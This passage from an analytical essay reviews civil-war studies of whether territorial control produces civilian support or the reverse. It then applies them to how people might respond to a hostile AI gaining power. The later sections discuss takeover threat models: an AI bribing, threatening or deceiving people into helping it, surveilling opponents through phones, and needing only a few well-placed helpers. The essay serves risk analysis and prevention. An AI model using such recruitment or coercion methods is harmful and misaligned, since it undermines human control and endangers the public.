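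#### Drunken gunners in Chechnya

In Chechnya, by contrast, insurgent attacks fell substantially in villages that Russian artillery had shelled. Jason Lyall compared attacks before and after the shelling in both shelled and unshelled villages. He argued that the choice of villages was close to random, partly because the gunners fired at random intervals and were often drunk.

Kocher and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. The Chechen insurgency was local and loosely organised, so a village might have been able to persuade its fighters to stop, whereas Vietnamese villagers had little hope of persuading a disciplined party with outside support. The two studies also measured different outcomes. Lyall's result is hard to read as evidence about control, however well the shelling approximated a lottery, because a fall in attacks, like the quiet places in Anders's estimates, can mean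 that either side has full control.

### Marines on one side, the Army on the other

Dell and Querubin's second comparison was between two American forces that treated civilians differently. The US Marines commanded Corps I, the northernmost military region of South Vietnam, and the Army commanded Corps II, just south of it. The Marines put small units into villages to work with local forces, and they built schools and clinics. The Army relied more on large raids and heavy firepower. According to the military historian Austin Long, when Army troops replaced a Marine division in several districts in 1967, people there became refugees five times as fast.

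Dell and Querubin compared hamlets within 25 km of the boundary. Those on the Marines' side were 24 points more likely to be in a group with good access to education and 56 points more likely to be in one with good health care. The Vietcong attacked these hamlets less and had an armed presence in fewer of them. But the Vietcong's political organisation was about equally common on both sides, and the combined measure of security was only 10 points better on the Marines' side, a difference that could be due to chance. The Marines may have kept armed Vietcong out without dislodging the residents who secretly worked for the Vietcong.

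Public opinion differed much more. People in the Marines' region were 16 points more likely to say they liked Americans and 38 points more likely to call the American presence beneficial. They also had more confidence in the South Vietnamese government, army and police.

These answers are the weakest part of the study. Only 13 surveyed hamlets lay within 25 km of the boundary, so Dell and Querubin compared places up to 100 km away, where it is much harder to assume that the two sides were otherwise similar. The surveys also began in March 1970, the month the Army took over command of the Marines' region. Any difference in the answers must therefore be an effect that outlasted the Marines' command or reflect an older difference between the two regions. People on both sides of the boundary also had reason to give polite answers if they thought an interviewer might report to the Americans.

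The boundary followed older provincial borders, so hamlets on opposite sides had different provincial officials as well as different American troops. Records from before the Marines arrived show similar levels of Vietcong attacks on both sides. This supports the comparison, but the provinces may still have differed in how well they were run.

If the results are right, two forces fighting for the same government got different responses from similar people. A theory based only on how many soldiers held a place would not explain this. But the Marines' conduct may also have given them firmer control, because soldiers who live in a village can watch it and protect it. We can't tell from the comparison whether people responded to the clinics or to having marines living among them.

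### The line through occupied France

After defeating France in 1940, Germany ruled the north and west directly and left most of the south to the French government at Vichy. Ferwerda and Miller (2014), in *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, used a regression discontinuity at the line between the two zones to estimate how the type of rule affected resistance, measured by acts of sabotage and armed attacks. They argued that the line's exact course was arbitrary from one municipality to the next.

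A study of occupied France found significantly less resistance where the Germans had handed authority to Vichy. It attributed this to co-optation, meaning that French political groups with a share in government had less reason to fight it. Resistance was more violent in areas dominated by groups that Vichy excluded. If this is right, prewar politics affected how people responded to the same ruler, which favours the view that support creates control.

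#### The railways

Kocher and Monteiro (2016), in *Lines of Demarcation*, objected that the demarcation line was not arbitrary with respect to railways. In two of the four departments they examined, it ran close to a major railway, and those two departments accounted for more than 76 percent of the sabotage. Within 20 km of the line, the average municipality on the German side was 3.6 km from a double-track railway, compared with 11.7 km on the Vichy side. An occupying army would have good reason to want the main railways in its own zone, where they would also attract saboteurs.

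Kocher and Monteiro then compared municipalities with a double-track railway only with each other, and did the same for those without one. The figures below use Ferwerda and Miller's own sabotage records for municipalities within 10 km of the line. The overall averages and the numbers of municipalities follow from the published group averages and sample sizes.

| | German zone | Vichy zone |
|---|---|---|
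| Municipalities with a double-track railway | 53 of 159 (33%) | 18 of 149 (12%) |
| Acts of sabotage per municipality with one | 2.81 | 2.61 |
| Acts of sabotage per municipality without one | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Acts of sabotage per municipality overall | 1.02 | 0.40 |

Sabotage was about two and a half times as common on the German side overall, but railways account for most of the gap. The two zones look almost the same once we separate municipalities by whether they had a railway. If a third of the Vichy municipalities had had one, and sabotage had followed Vichy's own rates for municipalities with and without railways, the Vichy average would have been 0.93 instead of 0.40.

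Attacks on people should depend less on railways, so they offer a second test. Kocher and Monteiro made eight comparisons of armed attacks between the zones, again separating places with and without railways. Only two showed more attacks on the German side, and none of the eight differences was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

Kocher and Monteiro show that the evidence for Ferwerda and Miller's conclusion is weak, but they don't show that the type of rule had no effect. The Vichy side had so few railway municipalities that the margin of error is wide. Among railway municipalities within 10 km, the data are consistent with anything from about two fewer acts of sabotage per municipality in the German zone to almost two and a half more.

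The design had another weakness near the line. Ferwerda and Miller dropped the municipalities that the line cut through, because they couldn't tell on which side an event there had happened. By Kocher and Monteiro's count, this removed 106 of the 119 municipalities within 2.5 km of the line, and a regression discontinuity depends most on the cases closest to the cut-off. German troops also moved into the Vichy zone in November 1942, so people on both sides of the line lived near German soldiers for the rest of the occupation.

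Ferwerda and Miller discussed the railways in a working paper, *Rail Lines and Demarcation Lines* (2015), which appeared before the published critique and which Kocher and Monteiro cite. The disagreement is partly about method. *Lines of Demarcation* argues that a natural experiment is only as trustworthy as the historical research showing how the accident behind it came about, and so has no automatic advantage over that research. The French case supports this. A researcher could not have learned from a statistical test to look for double-track railways, but might have thought of it by knowing why the Germans wanted them and which targets the resistance preferred to blow up.

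#### Towns that had served under Pétain

Another French study, *Heroes and Villains*, examines the effects of loyalty rather than control. Philippe Pétain, the Vichy leader, had been a hero of the battle of Verdun in 1916. The army rotated regiments through the front there in an order unrelated to their politics, and 53 percent of them happened to serve under him. Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues used intelligence files on 95,314 people to compare the regiments' home towns a generation later. Towns whose regiments had served under Pétain produced 7 percent more Nazi collaborators than other towns.

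Here the rotation of regiments changed an old loyalty, and the outcome measured was collaboration. Because the rotation was arbitrary, the towns should not have differed on average in how tightly the Germans or Vichy controlled them. The result is therefore good evidence that loyalties from before a war can affect whom people help during it. The effect is modest, since a town that would otherwise have produced 100 collaborators produced about 107. But a regiment's temporary service under one general is a mild influence, and a lifetime in a party or a church might matter much more.

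### When control itself changes

The Congolese price shocks changed where armed groups chose to rule, but they also changed local incomes, so they cannot isolate the effect of rule on support. A cleaner test needs something that changes control without otherwise affecting villagers' lives.

Liu's 2024 work on Zimbabwe comes closer, because its instrument is meant to shift rebel control. According to Kikuta and colleagues, Liu uses a place's distance from a neighbouring country that sponsored the rebels, who could more easily hold areas near their bases across the border. The outcome is long-term political development, so the study concerns the lasting effects of rebel rule, not whom civilians helped during the war.

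Rebels near their sponsor may also be better armed, so Kikuta and colleagues' warning about events that make one army stronger applies here. The researchers accept that distance may still work as an instrument for political development, if military strength does not separately affect that development. Using the same instrument to study loyalty could raise another problem. People who live near a border may have relatives on the other side, trade there or have sheltered there as refugees, and any of these could make them friendlier to the rebels before the rebels controlled anything.

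In October 2025, Kikuta and colleagues wrote that they knew of no study that identified the effect of territorial control with a regression discontinuity, or with any design other than an instrumental variable. The Vietnamese and French boundary studies are consistent with that statement, because the same South Vietnamese government claimed both sides of the corps boundary and the French line separated two forms of rule under one occupier.

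*A Glimpse of Freedom* (2022) covers a closer case, because people on either side of the line had different rulers. It studies Allied occupation and political resistance in East Germany, part of which American and British troops held for some weeks in 1945 before handing it to the Soviet Union. Where those troops stopped probably depended more on how fast they advanced than on the politics of the villages they reached. But the fighting was over, and no insurgents were asking villagers for food or names. East Germans could resent one ruler and miss another without having to choose which of two armed groups to help, and the control-first and support-first theories disagree about that choice.

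## What the causal direction implies for human responses to a dominant AI

Suppose an AI system with its own aims is gaining power over people who never agreed to its rule. It can pay some of them, threaten others and run services that many depend on. Some people know what it is doing and help it anyway, for example by guarding its computers or informing on its opponents. Whether control produces support or support produces control partly determines who those people would be and how much the public's present dislike of AI would protect anyone.

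No AI has ruled a population, so the comparison with civil war is an extrapolation from evidence about villages and armies.

### Why people might help an AI

Writers on AI takeover have had to guess why people would help an AI, since they have no helpers to interview as Wood interviewed Salvadoran peasants. Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, described bargains based on self-interest and fear in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. An AI could offer technology to governments that lagged behind their rivals, threaten leaders who refused, and point out that another government might accept if they did not. Shulman finds it plausible that human factions acting in their own interest, without having to like the AI, would do much of the work of subjugating humanity.

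His historical example is the Spanish conquest of Mexico. The conquistadors had better weapons but very few men, and most of the people who overthrew the Aztec empire were locals from groups that resented it. The Spanish later subjugated these allies too. The case fits both theories. The resentment predated the invasion, as the support-first view requires, but it led to this alliance only after the arrival of a newcomer who could win battles.

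In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also expect a new superintelligence to need people at first. The Spectator's discussion of the book mentions trickery, bribery, fear and seduction as ways to get their help. It also describes a 2002 experiment in which Yudkowsky played an AI that had two hours to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. At least two gatekeepers agreed, although the "AI" had nothing of value to offer. But they knew no real machine would get out, so the experiment is weak evidence about what people would do if the danger were real.

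Other helpers might act from conviction, such as the "AI successionists" described in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). According to Gizmodo, a paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit described a scenario in which such sympathisers help an AI escape human control. Others might help an AI without wanting humanity to disappear, because they think it would behave more morally than people and fear a human dictator more than a machine. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a tentative research note, argues that future AI systems may plausibly live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

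### Three forecasts

If support comes before control, surveys taken today should show who would help a dominant AI. The helpers would be people who already favour AI or resent the human authorities it threatens, and most others would refuse whenever they safely could.

If control creates support, people's present hostility to an AI offers little protection. Those who dislike the AI would cooperate once it could reward and punish them and looked likely to win. Looking likely to win could sway people even before the AI controlled anything. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on why people come to accept the idea of AI replacing them, describes the need to be on the "winning side" as a pressure to embrace whatever seems inevitable.

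In the mixed case, people resist until control passes a threshold that depends on their loyalty, as in Kikuta and colleagues' model. Mild critics would give in earlier than committed opponents, some of whom would never give in.

| | Support first | Control first | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who helps early | People who favour the AI or resent its human rivals | People it can most easily reward, punish and watch | People with weak loyalties who are also exposed to its power |
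| What its critics do as its power grows | Refuse when they safely can | Cooperate | Give in one by one, the most loyal last |
| What helpers do if it loses power | Many keep helping | Most stop | The reluctant ones stop first |
| What to measure today | Attitudes | Dependence on AI systems | Both |

The Afghan survey gives some reason to expect that hostility to a dominant AI would affect whether people helped it. Pashtun men resented harm by foreign troops far more than harm by the Taliban. An AI would be more foreign than any army, so people might excuse very little of what it did, and its threats could lose it more help than they gained. American bombing seems to have had roughly that effect in Vietnam. But an AI that could punish its opponents without harming anyone else would give everyone else a reason to obey.

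### What people think of AI now

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of randomly sampled Americans, all of which found more negative views of AI than positive ones. In one of them, conducted by the Pew Research Center in June 2026, 52 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. In a separate Quinnipiac poll that September, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

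On the support-first view, these figures suggest that a hostile AI would find few willing helpers in the United States, though it might find more elsewhere. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup asked.

These answers have an advantage over wartime surveys, because few people today fear that an AI will punish them for criticising it. Votes cast before a war have a similar advantage. But the pollsters did not ask about the issue that would later matter, which was also the weakness of the French votes of 1936. Someone's excitement about a chatbot may not predict whether they would help an AI that was threatening their government.

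The surveys also leave out what people think of the alternative to AI. The Aztecs' enemies did not have to like Spain to ally with it, and a person who dislikes AI may dislike the local police more. A useful forecast that assumes support creates control would need to compare people's opinions of both.

Attitudes can also change quickly. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. A forecast based on the 2022 figure would have been wrong by 14 points a year later, even though no AI had gained control over people in that time.

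### Using AI without siding with it

Dislike has not stopped Americans from using AI. In August 2026, 53 percent of US employees used it at work at least a few times a year, 32 percent at least a few times a week and 16 percent daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. In a much larger survey that summer, 45 percent of workers used AI for their work at least once a month, which is compatible with Gallup's figures (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, *AI and Time at Work*, 2026). Yet 68 percent of Americans who use AI every day say they are worried, according to a Gallup survey for Microsoft reported in Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026).

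These users are in a very different situation from the Vietnamese refugees who cooperated with a government they resented. An employee who asks a chatbot to draft a letter is serving her own ends. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users told Gallup they now spend less time searching and writing. The software does what she asks, it cannot punish her for stopping, and her letter betrays nobody. Her subscription supports the company that makes the chatbot, somewhat as a tax supports an armed group, but she can cancel it or buy from a competitor.

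Any pressure to use AI usually comes from people. Gallup found that in organisations that had adopted AI, employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported its use were 1.7 times as likely to use it at least a few times a week. They may use it to please their manager, or enthusiastic teams may tend to have enthusiastic managers.

People also judge AI's effect on themselves more favorably than its effect on society. In the February 2026 survey behind Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI's impact on society, them will be more negative*, 40 percent expected a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, but only 31 percent expected one on themselves. Someone can consistently think that AI is bad for the country and useful to them personally. Neither high use nor high concern therefore shows whether people would side with a hostile AI or resist it.

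According to Google, 86 percent of people who use AI a lot are excited about it, compared with 29 percent of people who don't use it. As with control and support in the villages, the cause could run either way: use may create approval, approval may lead to use, or a well-paid office job may encourage both. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a scientist at Gallup, told Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, that Gallup's data also show a strong link between frequent use, trust and low worry, but not which causes which.

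According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), the share of American adults who use chatbots rose substantially between 2024 and 2026, while concern about AI barely changed. This is some evidence against the idea that use alone leads to approval. But users can switch a chatbot off, so it doesn't control them in the relevant sense, and the trend can't show how control would affect approval.

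### Where the comparison breaks down

#### Control that people hand over

An army can seize a village whose residents all oppose it. An AI might instead gain influence because people adopt it willingly, so its control would result from their approval from the start. If a later survey found that the people who relied on the AI most also supported it most, that would be little evidence of how its control had affected their opinions.

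Kulveit and colleagues (2025) described a path of this kind, which they called gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that Kulveit and colleagues contrast this path with a sudden loss of human control. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation. As AI replaces more of that work, institutions have less need to serve people. This can happen without any AI planning a takeover or anyone siding with an AI.

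However, adoption does not always reflect approval. In August 2026, 49% of US employees told Gallup that their organisation had integrated AI. A firm may adopt AI because its competitors have, whatever its staff think. In that case, the willingness of managers and officials comes first, and a poll of the general public would miss it.

#### Monitoring without informers

Patel pointed out to Shulman that the Vietcong and the Taliban had outlasted a far better-armed opponent. Shulman replied that the Americans could destroy any fixed position but, given their ethical and legal constraints, could not easily suppress resistance person by person. He thinks an AI would be very good at this, because it could interpret what billions of phone cameras and microphones pick up.

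If he is right, an AI's opponents could not rely on their neighbours' silence the way insurgents do. Unlike the armed groups in Kikuta and colleagues' model, an AI might identify informers even where it had little physical presence. It could then deter even quite committed opponents, so prior loyalties would matter less than they do in civil wars.

Shulman's argument assumes that the AI already dominates the territory militarily. Before that point, people could leave their phones at home, and governments could disconnect the systems watching them.

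#### A few helpers may be enough

An AI might need cooperation from far fewer people than an armed group does, since an armed group still depends on most civilians staying silent. Shulman notes that the more an AI can strengthen its allies, the fewer allies it needs. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* makes a similar argument about human leaders, who would no longer have to win human supporters if they could replace soldiers and officials with loyal AI systems.

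Average public opinion predicts little if a hostile AI needs only a few human helpers. In the Ipsos survey that Roser cites, only 2 percent of Americans called AI "extremely good" for society, but that is more than 5 million adults. If one in a thousand of them would knowingly help a hostile AI, it would have over 5,000 helpers. The danger would then depend on whether any of them had access to data centres, weapons or senior officials, which no national poll can measure.

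Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would need people's help at first. If they are right, existing loyalties should matter most early on, when the AI is least able to reward or threaten people. Kalyvas thinks loyalties also matter most early on in civil wars.

#### Promises that people can't check

Armed groups have some reason to keep their promises to civilians, because they will continue to need food and information from them. An AI that expected to manage without people would have less reason to do so. Shulman accepts that people would find it hard to know whether the AI's promises of good treatment were true, but adds that it could provide some benefits immediately.

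Some simple algebra shows how much credibility matters. Suppose a person thinks the AI will win with probability p, and that if it wins it will keep its promise to helpers with probability k. The promised reward is worth 1. If the AI loses, other people punish its helpers, at a cost of 1. Helping also costs m in conscience or shame, whoever wins, and refusing is worth 0. The person helps if

pk > (1 − p) + m

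or, rearranged,

p > (1 + m)/(1 + k)

| Cost to conscience (m) | Promise certain (k = 1) | Even chance it is kept (k = 0.5) | One chance in four (k = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 75% | Never helps | Never helps |

Each percentage is how likely an AI victory must seem before the person helps. When promises are doubtful, only people with few scruples or great confidence in the AI will help, and the most reluctant person never does. The AI's strength also discourages help in this case, because people have less reason to expect a reward the more easily it could win alone.

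Threats weaken this protection. If a victorious AI would do 1 unit of harm to everyone who had refused, k + 1 in the formula becomes k + 2. The most reluctant person would then help once an AI victory seemed more than 67 percent likely, even with only a one in four chance of a reward. But this assumes that the AI would reliably keep another promise, to spare its helpers.

The fate of Spain's Mexican allies gives people a reason to refuse such bargains together. Astral Codex Ten's *Tales of Takeover in CCF World* suggests that Native Americans keep their rights partly because other groups fear that a government able to revoke those rights could revoke theirs too. The same fear might keep a coalition against an AI united, at least until one member thought the others were about to make a deal with it.

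### Which precautions follow

If support creates control, the main task is to shape attitudes. Vox's call for a new humanism to counter the successionists is one attempt to do this. Reducing people's grievances against their own governments and employers might do more, because the Mexican example suggests that an invader can recruit people who merely hate its rival. Since a few well-placed helpers could be enough, organisations would also need to be careful about whom they trust with critical systems.

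If control creates support, persuading people to oppose an AI is a poor defence, since they would give in once it controlled them. The priority is then to keep an AI from gaining the power to reward, punish and monitor people. Shulman, reasoning from his view of surveillance, similarly concludes that people would have to prevent a takeover long before anyone could organise a rebellion.

The control-first view is also a reason to protect hospitals, payment systems and communications that work without a dominant AI, so that people can more easily refuse its demands. People would also need a safe way to report what the AI was doing. Without one, those who would like to oppose it might hold back, as communist sympathisers in Long An did while the government was present.

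Amnesty for people who helped the AI under pressure is harder to judge. It would make changing sides easier, but in the algebra above it also lowers the penalty for helping in the first place. Limiting the amnesty to people who came forward early, while the outcome was still uncertain, would reduce this problem.

Limiting what AI systems control is the safer choice if nobody knows which theory is right. If control creates support, governments that rely on public hostility to an AI would lose that protection as the AI gained control, which is when they would need it. The limits would still help if support creates control, because a hostile AI would have less to offer its supporters. But they would also delay some of AI's benefits and could leave a few people in charge of very powerful systems, a danger Forethought describes in its work on coups.

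Limits of this kind need political backing, so present attitudes matter even if control comes before support. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent of Americans held that view. They might not resist an AI that could already punish them, but for now they can vote to limit AI without fear of reprisal.
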